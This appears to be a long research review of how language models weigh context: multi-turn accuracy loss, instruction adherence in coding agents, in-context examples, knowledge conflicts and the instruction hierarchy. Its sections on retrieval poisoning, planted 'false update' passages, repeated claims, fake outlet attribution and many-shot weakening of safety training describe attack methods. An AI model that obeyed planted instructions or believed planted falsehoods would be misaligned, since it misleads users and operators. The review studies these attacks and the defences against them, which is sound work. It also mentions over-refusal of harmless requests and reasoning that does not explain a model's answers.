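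Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times to find out whether the models had become less able or less consistent. Ability, measured as the score a model reached in roughly its best run, fell by 16 percent, while the gap between good and bad runs grew by 112 percent. Models often answered before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on those early answers when the facts arrived. At temperature zero, which makes single answers much more consistent, GPT-4o's good and bad conversations still differed by around 30 points.

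Repeating earlier information recovered part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 when it received each request all at once and 59 when it received the request in pieces. Repeating all earlier information in every message raised the score to 65, and restating everything once at the end raised it to 77. Starting a new conversation with the full request should work better still, because the context would no longer contain the early wrong answers.

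Those early answers account for only part of the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed 2,973 finished conversations with all of the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average. In 64 percent of 237 conversations that had gone badly, replacing at least one of the replies on its own improved the outcome, though most single replacements changed nothing. A few bad replies seem to cause most of the damage, and they are hard to identify in advance.

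Newer models still have this weakness. Li and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and in about a third of the comparisons the model did clearly worse when the task came in pieces over a conversation than when it came all at once. How much worse depended on the model and the task, and models that did better on complete tasks did not necessarily hold up better in conversation.

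A simulated user who gives out one fact at a time is artificial. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real follow-up questions from patients, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may be harder, so the conversation may not account for the whole drop. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also found losses with every retrieval method tested, partly because a search based on fragments of a question returns different documents from a search based on the whole question.

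### Long contexts and long sessions

Context length alone lowers accuracy only near a model's limit. Eliav filled contexts with facts about 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, which no model could have learned in training, and asked about single facts. Up to 64,000 tokens, all five models answered almost perfectly. At 128,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38 percent correctly when the facts came as plain text and 82 to 87 percent in the other formats. At 512,000, Claude Sonnet 5 answered between 67 and 87 percent correctly.

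The models never made up an answer to a question that the text didn't cover, but they increasingly declined to answer at all. When a question contained a false statement about something in the text, Haiku declined 90 percent of the time at 128,000 tokens and Sonnet 5 declined 79 percent of the time at 512,000.

Finding a fact on request is a different job from obeying a standing instruction throughout a session. Developers often complain that a system prompt fades as a conversation goes on. Coding agents offer a good place to test this, since they read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session and then write code for a long time. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One instruction in the file told the agent to begin every function, a named block of code, with a particular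 comment. Without the file, the agent never wrote the comment. With it, compliance hardly depended on how the file was arranged:

| Feature of the instructions | Settings compared | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position of the instruction | Top, quarter, middle, three quarters, bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
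| Number of files | One, two, four | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| Contradictory instruction in a second file | Absent, present | 64%, 64% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. For length and contradiction, the data suggest there is no effect within the range tested. For position and the number of files, they rule out only effects larger than about six points. The results therefore don't support the common advice to keep such files short, at least for files of up to 500 lines. The coding task made a much greater difference, with compliance at 84 percent when the agent built a button and 45 percent when it reorganised an existing sidebar.

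McMillan also found that the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6 percent with each further function the agent wrote. At that rate, an agent that starts at 75 percent compliance would be down to about 57 percent by its fifteenth function. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test. Compliance did not decline overall when the agent built a login system, but it fell steeply when the agent built an analytics dashboard. In the dashboard's component files, which hold reusable parts of a page, compliance was 98 percent over the first three functions and 14 percent from the sixteenth on.

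In files that defined whole pages and layouts, the agent kept following the instruction at a high rate even late in a session, which suggests that it hadn't simply forgotten the instruction as its context grew. McMillan's sessions each began with a single request and tested one trivial instruction, so they don't show how well a model follows a system prompt over weeks of conversation. For rules that a program can check, McMillan recommends automatic checks of the finished code and tools that repeat the rule to the agent while it works.

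## How strongly do examples in the context steer behaviour?

If the email assistant keeps writing long summaries despite its instructions, the operator can put two short sample summaries in the system prompt. Unlike an instruction, which names the property the operator wants, an example shows a complete output, including unstated properties such as its tone, the order of its points and the details it leaves out. The model has to infer what the examples have in common, and it can pick up a pattern the operator didn't intend.

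### Random labels and flipped labels

Most experiments on examples use classification, because a program can score it. Each example pairs a text with a label, such as a film review with "positive" or "negative", and the model must label a new text. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the labels need to be correct. They gave 16 examples each to models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, then replaced every label with one drawn at random from the possible labels. Performance fell by 0 to 5 percentage points and in most cases stayed well above the level without examples.

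Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Using more than eight examples improved scores little further. The models seemed to use the examples to learn what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible, and then to do the task as they had learned to do it in training.

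A year later, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels instead, marking every positive review in the examples "negative" and every negative one "positive", but still scored the models against the true labels. The accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent to 22.5 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the model had largely adopted the reversed meaning. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing.

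Both results can hold because flipped labels consistently support a different rule, while random labels don't. In a task with two labels, random ones are right about half the time, so a model can fall back on what it learned in training. With flipped labels, a model that can learn from the pairing will follow the new rule. Model size matters too. The largest model that Min and colleagues tested, the original GPT-3, also couldn't adopt the flipped labels in the later experiment.

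Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured separately how well models recognise a familiar task and how well they learn a new rule from examples. They tested recognition with random labels, which contain no rule to learn. To test learning, they removed the task description and used arbitrary symbols as labels, so the model had to work out the rule from the example pairs. Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and examples were added, while accuracy with symbols rose with both. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with symbols as with ordinary labels.

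Training models to follow instructions made it harder for examples to override the label meanings they had already learned. When all the labels in the examples were flipped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM, measured against the original labels, fell as low as 31 percent, but versions trained to follow instructions never fell below chance. Small models remain poor at following flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025) found in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* that small models gave the flipped label for about 52 percent of film reviews, which is close to chance.

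### Examples that all have the same answer

Correctly labelled examples can mislead a model if they leave out some of the possible answers. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave base models eight examples and asked them to label descriptions of dogs. Qwen3-8B labelled 86 percent of the dogs correctly when the examples' labels were balanced, 42 percent when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were.

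Liu also replaced the labels with five different nonsense words. The models gave those five words between 42 and 67 percent of the probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2 percent. They apparently treated the labels in the examples as the only permitted answers. All six models in the main test were small (at most 8 billion weights) and had no chat training. In one small chat model, using the proper chat template reduced the gap between balanced and one-sided examples to 18 points. An operator whose assistant sorts mail into urgent and routine can easily take the precaution of including examples of both.

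### From ten examples to thousands

Early models had room for only a few dozen examples. As contexts grew, researchers began to supply hundreds or thousands, which they call many-shot in-context learning. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed that this can overcome biases from training. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, 2024) tested models on five classification tasks with 6 to 151 labels each. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model, adapted to read 80,000 tokens, by an average of 36.8 points.

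With so many examples, the operator's choice of examples matters less. On a set of banking questions, choosing examples that resembled the question beat choosing at random by 51.5 points with one example, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. The order of randomly chosen examples also mattered less. But grouping all the examples with the same label together lowered accuracy by 25.7 points in a test with 1,169 examples, so an operator who pastes in a spreadsheet sorted by label could lose much of the benefit.

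The strongest models of the time gained less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B improved at first on the task with 151 labels but soon levelled off, and part of their gain came from no longer inventing labels. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) found in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* that more examples improved classification and summarisation but had no clear effect on translation or reasoning.

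### A formula for the tipping point

As examples are added to the context, accuracy on a familiar task usually climbs and then flattens. A behaviour that the model would rarely show unprompted follows an S-shaped curve, changing little at first and then rising rapidly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for that curve. It uses Bayes' rule, as Wolf and colleagues did, but takes logarithms, so that the prior odds and the evidence from the examples add instead of multiplying.

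If every example counted equally, the evidence term would grow in proportion to N, the number of examples. Earlier measurements had shown that later examples count for less, so Bigelow and colleagues let the term grow as a power of N below one. They also include activation steering, in which a developer changes the model's internal state directly instead of its context. The developer records the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) on two contrasting sets of prompts, takes the difference between the averages, and adds a multiple of that difference while the model runs. The complete formula is

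ln(odds) = b + γN¹⁻ᵅ + am

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, γ is the weight of the first example, and α sets how quickly further examples lose weight. The strength of the steering is m, and a is its effect per unit. Steering changes the starting point whatever the context contains, while examples add evidence on top. The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the sum passes zero, which happens at

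N* = (−(b + am) / γ)^(1/(1 − α))

Suppose a behaviour has prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and the first example doubles them. If every further example also doubles them, the behaviour tips at the tenth, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If α is 0.5, the evidence grows only with the square root of N, and the tipping point moves to about 100 examples:

| Examples | Chance of the behaviour if each doubles the odds | Chance if α is 0.5 |
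|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.9% |
| 15 | 97% | 1.4% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 51% |
| 225 | Over 99.9% | 97% |

In the first case, a developer who tests the model with five examples sees almost no change in its behaviour, but ten more examples change it completely. Steering moves the tipping point by an amount that depends on α. If steering raises the prior odds tenfold, the tipping point comes three examples earlier in the first case and about 55 earlier in the second.

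Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas that chat training normally suppresses, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. They gave the model 0 to 128 examples of in-character answers, steered it at various strengths, and asked whether it would make a given statement, yes or no. They fitted the formula's four constants to the results at some steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at the others. The predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and the predicted tipping points at 0.97. The fit was about as good for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, although Qwen's tipping points were harder to predict (0.91). Llama 3.1 70B took on the personas after only a few examples.

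The formula also fitted a task with flipped sentiment labels, which took many more examples than the personas did. It stopped fitting under very strong steering, when the answers drifted towards chance. A developer has to measure its constants separately for each model and behaviour, and they describe averages over many runs, not single replies. But after measuring part of the curve, the developer can estimate where the rest will bend.

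Researchers have also shown that large numbers of examples can weaken a model's safety training. Developers therefore have to test a model in long contexts to know how it will behave in them.

### Examples against an instruction

The persona experiments included no instruction that conflicted with the examples. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested examples that directly contradicted an instruction. The user first asked for a certain kind of answer to every question, such as the single word "USA". The researchers then inserted up to 50 prewritten exchanges in which the assistant answered "EU" instead, and recorded how the model answered the next question. Besides fixed phrases, they tested varied tasks, such as translating into Russian when the earlier replies were in French.

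| Model | Contrary replies before it obeyed at most half the time: fixed phrases | Varied tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | More than 50 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 1 or 2 | 43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 2 |

General ability did not predict resistance on the fixed phrases. Llama 3.3, an older model, did best by a wide margin, and Camassa and Shiller could not explain why. Most models resisted for longer on the varied tasks, and two further tests on three models suggest that this was because the replies varied. In one, the model had to read each question to label it "science" or "humanities", but these one-word answers were as easy to override as "USA". In the other, the model wrote facts freely on a fixed topic unrelated to the question, and these replies were much harder to override.

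Some models' compliance depended heavily on the content of the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed 87 percent of the time when told to repeat that it loves being helpful or that the earth is round, and 6 percent of the time when told to repeat the opposite. The difference for Llama 3.3 was one percentage point. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2's average compliance on the varied tasks from 57 to 92 percent. It also raised compliance for Hermes-4 70B, though this model sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning and then gave the other one.

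Asking a model how it will behave is much less reliable than testing it. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction 14 percent of the time but followed it 93 percent of the time.

Even one sentence can act as a counterexample to an instruction and outweigh it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to read one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence about a cat chasing something small and grey. Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word (here "letter") from 0 to 59 percent. Adding an ordinary sentence between the instruction and the test sentence, such as one about a mouse eating crumbs, was enough to make "mouse" the likelier word again. Without the instruction, such sentences had almost no effect.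 They tested only one model of modest size, and stronger models may apply the definition more reliably.

These conflicts can arise without an attacker. An agent's context fills up with its own earlier output, so each time the agent breaks a rule, it adds an example of breaking that rule to its context. This could partly explain why compliance fell over McMillan's long coding sessions, although the experiment was not designed to test this.

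### What examples cannot supply

Examples work well when a model has an ability but doesn't use it. Vision-language models, which read images as well as text, often answer that a peacock has two legs when the picture has been edited to show three. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed the models other pictures with correct answers before asking about an image. Some of these pictures were of animals with the wrong number of legs. With 16 examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B rose by 27.2 points on images that contradicted its expectations, but by only 2.9 on ordinary images. Teaching the answer format alone should have improved both about equally.

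The 8-billion-weight version gained much less, and examples made it worse at judging which way an object faces in the altered images. On the leg-counting task, the larger models' accuracy on ordinary animals fell by 6 to 7 points, probably because they now counted the legs, imperfectly, instead of recalling the right number.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues found similar evidence inside language models in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026). They arranged fruit names on a hidden grid, gave the model a long walk from neighbour to neighbour, and asked which fruit lay two steps to the right of another. Adding solved puzzles with different arrangements to the context improved the answers of three Qwen3 models, with diminishing gains up to 32 examples. The researchers could read the grid from the model's internal state equally well with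 or without the solved puzzles, but erasing that information harmed the answers more when the context included them. The examples had therefore mainly led the model to use a representation of the grid that it had already built.

A few examples add little when the model lacks the knowledge a task requires. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), three examples changed GPT-5's accuracy at its highest reasoning setting from 61.1 to 60.4 percent. Models with 8 billion parameters trained on thousands of labelled pairs of ideas did better. Examples also add little when chat training has already made the task clear, as *FewMMBench* (2026) found for most models that work with both images and text.

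Examples can still adjust a model's standard of judgement when that standard is hard to put into words. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), models rated the suicide risk in Reddit posts. Adding 32 examples raised their agreement with human raters on severity from 0.70 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect, but barely changed their score for choosing the right category (0.56 to 0.57).

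## When a document contradicts what the model learned, which does it believe?

Documents in the context can change what a model states as fact, even when they contain no instructions. If a page in the customer's files says that the travel policy allows £400 a night for hotels, the email assistant will probably repeat that figure, even if it is wrong. Anyone who can edit the page can therefore control the answer.

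The model learned no answer about the hotel limit in training that could contradict the page. For other questions, it has learned an answer, and the document may contradict it. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. To test how a model handles one, they ask a question without any document and record the answer. They then ask again with a document that gives a different answer, and count how often the model gives the document's answer, its original answer or neither.

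### Current models usually follow the document

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film. The "document" was a single sentence asserting a wrong answer. When this sentence simply came before the question, most of the models almost always repeated the wrong answer.

The models were less likely to accept the sentence when the conversation showed their unaided answer as an earlier reply and the user then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. Fame, measured by Wikipedia page views, now made a large difference for four of the five models.

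| Model | Followed the sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

The last column covers only 100 of the questions and leaves out replies that gave neither answer. The first column overstates how often the sentence overrode what the models knew, because they could answer only 40 to 62 percent of the questions on their own. But even for the most famous third of the subjects, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the single sentence 99 percent of the time.

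The operator's instruction had the largest effect. When told to answer only from the document, all five models almost always gave the false answer. The last column shows the results when the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge instead.

That instruction protected GPT-5.2 much less in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025). Told to rely on its own knowledge, the model answered 89.2 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly when the accompanying passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8 percent when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7 percent when the contradiction was plausible. The plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one defensible answer, so they were much more convincing than a bare sentence. Telling a model to trust its own knowledge probably protects better against crude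 falsehoods than against well-written ones.

The opposite instruction, to answer only from the passage, doesn't always work either. When Sun and colleagues gave it to GPT-5.2, the model scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on ones that matched what it had learned. The conflict matters least when the model only has to put given data into words. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) had models write prose from true and false facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. The texts based on false facts scored only 0.05 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5, although the gap was three to four times larger with a different model as judge.

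A model's explanation does little to show why it chose one source over the other. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a document that called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. It partly accepted this under one prompt and rejected it under another, but listed the same three facts about his life in its reasoning both times. Across 71 such reversals by eight models, the reasoning behind opposite answers was almost as similar as the reasoning behind matching ones. Only GPT-4o's reasoning reliably changed with its answer.

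### What makes a false document persuasive

Early experiments seemed to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in passages and found that models kept their trained answers about 47 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed about 96 percent of them. Jeripity Venkata, who reviews both, argues that swapping a name leaves a passage whose other details still fit the original person, so the model can detect the inconsistency. That explanation is plausible but untested in the newer experiments. The two older studies also used different generations of models.

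In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how a document's plausibility affects whether a model believes it. They took 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, and altered the answer in each supporting document by varying amounts. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which the original document gave as 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It accepted 45 mg when the altered document said so, but answered 20 mg when the document said 300 mg.

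Models followed a document less often when its value was further from their own answer. They also followed it less often when they were more confident, measured by the probability they assigned to the answer they gave without the document. For every ten-percentage-point increase in that probability, the rate at which they followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject. The later results on famous people and implausible passages fit both patterns.

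*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents are least persuasive on facts that are disputed or change over time, and that whether a fact is of this kind predicts resistance better than popularity does. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect using the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry and found none, but most of the questions in that test concerned settled facts about films and books. If the effect holds for current models, they resist documents most on the subjects where their training is most likely to be out of date.

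### Planting a document

To exploit this, an attacker has to get a false document into the context. This is possible in systems that use retrieval (often called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), because they may draw on web pages, shared folders or public encyclopedias. Planting false documents in such a collection is called retrieval poisoning.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) identified two conditions for a planted passage to produce the attacker's chosen false answer. The search must rank the passage among the closest matches to the question, and the model must then take its answer from it. When they planted five passages per question in a collection of 2.7 million, the model gave the chosen false answer to 97 percent of questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set. The attacker needed to know the question in advance, but could not read the collection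 or query the model, and did not know how the retriever (the program that searches the collection) worked. Another version of the attack assumed access to the retriever's internal parameters, which is realistic if the system uses a public retriever.

If a system retrieves five passages, five planted ones can fill every place and leave the model nothing to compare them with. But *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that one was enough to manipulate answers. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested this on newer models, with one planted passage of at most 100 words in a system that retrieved five. They used 300 questions that the system answered correctly without the attack. The table shows how often the false answer appeared in the reply, averaged over three sets of questions.

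| Model | Plain false statement | False expert support | False update | Explicit denial of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 77% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 79% | 40% |

These rates are probably somewhat too high, because replies that mentioned the false answer only to reject it also counted as successes, but the differences between the columns are still informative. GPT-5.5 resisted three kinds of passage better than GPT-5.2 did, but false updates worked about twice as well on it as anything else in the table. A model that has learned its knowledge goes out of date may be especially likely to accept a claim that something has changed.

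Retrieval in laboratory tests is also simpler than in working systems. *Confundo* (2026) points out that working systems split documents into chunks before storing them, and reports that earlier attacks worked only when this step did not apply, for instance because the documents were short. A passage of under 100 words may well stay in one piece, so this objection is weaker against the newer single-passage attacks.

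### When the true document is there too

In the older experiments, retrieving more documents made models less likely to follow a false one. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the false one, GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for the false one in 38 percent of cases, down from 58 percent. It used correct documents almost as often as before. Claude Opus benefited less. It followed false documents 24 percent of the time instead of 29, but its use of correct ones fell from 90 to 78 percent.

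Agents that search for themselves have done much worse. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one misleading document to the material that research agents could find. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7 to 15.7 percent, although it retrieved the true document in all 100 tasks that the researchers traced. It also searched less, averaging 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1, so it seems to have treated the misleading document as settling the question. With the misleading document added, accuracy was 26 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

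The same thing happened in *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which built an artificial internet and placed one plausible false article at the top of the search results. The accuracy of six leading models fell sharply, and they hardly searched any further, though they had unlimited access to true pages. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), a single misleading document raised the average rate at which agents reported a false conclusion from zero to 54.7 percent. All three experiments used documents designed to mislead, so the figures don't measure how often an ordinary search will mislead a model.

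Planted documents can mislead a model even when they are true. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, added true documents that answered a slightly different question from the one asked. Search agents' accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by as much as 17.3.

### The cost of distrust

A developer could train or instruct a model to rely less on its documents, but retrieval is useful only if the model follows them. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o correctly answered 9 percent of the questions about recent news on its own and 97 percent when given the right article. A model that ignored its documents would be hard to mislead, but nobody could update or correct it without retraining. However, if a model always follows its documents, it will adopt false corrections as readily as true ones.

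Models can do better than a fixed preference for either the document or what they learned. When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o followed the document 61 percent of the time and Claude Opus 31 percent. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both followed the document 90 percent of the time. Opus therefore resisted false documents more often than GPT-4o without following correct ones less often.

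Attempts to add such judgement from outside have helped models resist wrong documents but made them less likely to follow correct ones. Wu and colleagues had a model answer with and without the document, then kept the answer with the higher confidence relative to the model's usual confidence in each case. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 percent and made it follow wrong documents about two thirds less often, but it kept a wrong answer despite a correct document four times as often. *When Context Misleads* (2026), which steers each word of the answer towards memory or the document, likewise found that strong correction helps the model resist misleading text, while weak correction keeps it faithful to the document. The best balance came from adjusting for whether the user wanted the true answer or what the document said.

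Some defenses can protect established facts well, but their effect can vary by model. When Zhurekbay and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reconcile the retrieved passages with its own knowledge before answering, the success rate of false updates fell from 84 to 6 percent. On the smaller GPT-5-mini, it fell only from 77 to 65 percent. Splitting the passages into groups, answering from each and taking a vote lowered the rate more evenly, to 22 percent on GPT-5.2 and 18 percent on GPT-5-mini.

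A model can't use its memory to check a fact it never learned. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested TrustRAG, a filter that removes passages that conflict with each other or with the model's knowledge, on questions about invented news events. With no attack under way, the filter removed 91 percent of the retrieved documents. Accuracy fell from 29.1 to 5.8 percent, close to the 3.3 percent the model scored without documents. On HotpotQA, an older set of questions based on Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 49.1 to 43.7 percent, because the model could answer many of the questions from memory. Tests on familiar facts therefore greatly understate how much such filters would reduce accuracy for an assistant answering from a company's private files.

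### Does it help to know the source?

When two documents conflict, models, like people, respond to where each came from. In *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), 13 open models read conflicting tables about invented people and places, with each table attributed to an invented source. Overall, the models favored government agencies most, then newspapers, and private individuals and social media users least.

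Repetition overturned that ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's, although the second copy added no evidence. Attributing a single copy to two users had little effect, so the models were reacting to repeated text more than to the number of people behind it. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases did not fully restore the original ranking. Further training of a small Gemma model, combined with a prompt about credibility, removed up to 79 percent of the effect of repetition. An attacker who can plant several copies of a claim may therefore not need a credible source.

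Attackers can also make their text more convincing by attributing it to a reputable source. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that the name of a news outlet outweighed the quality of an article's evidence for models that read both images and text. A prompt to ignore the outlet and weigh only the evidence cut this effect by 89 percent. This protects against false attribution, but it also discards the outlet's name when it is genuine.

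A source's past accuracy should be more useful than its name. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) told models about two sources that disagreed, one of which had been right more often. They asked the models which source was more reliable and, separately, which claim to accept. They then swapped the two sources' records and measured how much the models' choice of claim changed.

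| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Change in choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could identify the better source, but some made almost no use of that information when choosing. GPT-5.4 responded more to whether the reports rested on independent evidence, which moved its choice by 70 points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. An operator who supplies track records therefore has to test whether the chosen model acts on them. Stating the principle for weighing sources may help. Doing so made two Qwen models 39 and 47 points more sensitive to the records than giving them only an organised list of the evidence.

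Flawed evidence also influences models that can detect the flaw. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace discussion in which one of four sources disagreed with the rest. In one version, the dissenter backed a claim about customer retention with an impossibly precise margin of error. The models identified this flaw at least 95 percent of the time when they reviewed the claim alone. But within the discussion, impossible statistics increased the dissenter's influence about three quarters as much as valid ones did, averaged over three topics.

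A checklist of the exact flaws to look for reduced the influence of the impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 by more than half, but also reduced the influence of valid statistics by about a quarter. On Qwen 32B, the checklist increased the influence of both. Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings produce general scepticism instead of discernment. This is fair for the group as a whole but slightly understates how well Opus distinguished impossible statistics from valid ones.

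A warning label can also make a model less likely to use correct information. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 records that assigned codes to invented items, and let it decline to answer. When the records came with extra data and cautions marking them as unchecked, the model's use of correct codes fell from 11 of 12 trials to 3 of 12, while its use of false codes went from 14 of 24 trials to 15 of 24. The samples were small, and when Bronder repeated the test without the label four days later, the model adopted only 7 of 24 false codes.

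In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool for looking up the correct code. The model used the tool in all 144 trials and never adopted a false code. But few real questions come with a lookup tool that is always right. The agents in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* still adopted some false conclusions even when their prompts told them to verify evidence and a second agent searched for support for each claim in the finished report.

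## Which instruction wins when the system prompt, the user and a document disagree?

The texts in a context can conflict in their instructions as well as in their facts. Suppose the operator's system prompt tells the email assistant to write in English and never to forward mail without asking. The customer wants the summary in French, and a stranger's email tells the assistant to forward the sales figures. The model can't obey all of them, so it has to rely on the ranking of sources it learned in training, which researchers call the instruction hierarchy.

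### The ranking and its first training data

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed that system messages should outrank user messages, which should outrank tool output. A model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction if it fits the purpose of the higher-ranking ones. If an operator sets up a chatbot to sell cars, the chatbot should speak Spanish when a customer asks, but it should refuse to sell a car for a dollar or answer an unrelated question about fluid dynamics. They call the first request "aligned" and the other two "misaligned".

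The researchers produced training data for both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they had a language model split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, spread the parts over the system and user messages, and trained the target model to respond as it would have to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they mostly trained the target model to respond as if it had never seen them, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed. They also trained another model to plant misleading instructions in web search results, then trained the target model to give its original answer anyway.

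"The Instruction Hierarchy" fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of its instruction ranking and compared it with a model that had the same training without those examples. Resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63 percent, and resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30 percent, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Describing the ranking in the system prompt worked much less well than training on it. On two sets of harmless requests, some of which were written to look like attacks, the model trained on the ranking refused more often than the comparison model.

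The training treated every instruction in tool output as misaligned, which is too strict for some jobs. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) give the example of an email whose sender asks when a product will be released. The assistant should only report the question if the user wants a summary of new mail, but should answer it if the user wants new mail answered, unless the system prompt forbids sharing such details.

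OpenAI has since added a rank. System messages now carry OpenAI's own rules, and operators write "developer messages", which come between system and user messages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, define the ranking exactly in *IH-Challenge*. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that the i-th role's instructions allow, counting down from the highest rank. Then

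Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Each role narrows the choice that higher roles have left open, and the model ignores instructions that would leave nothing to choose from.

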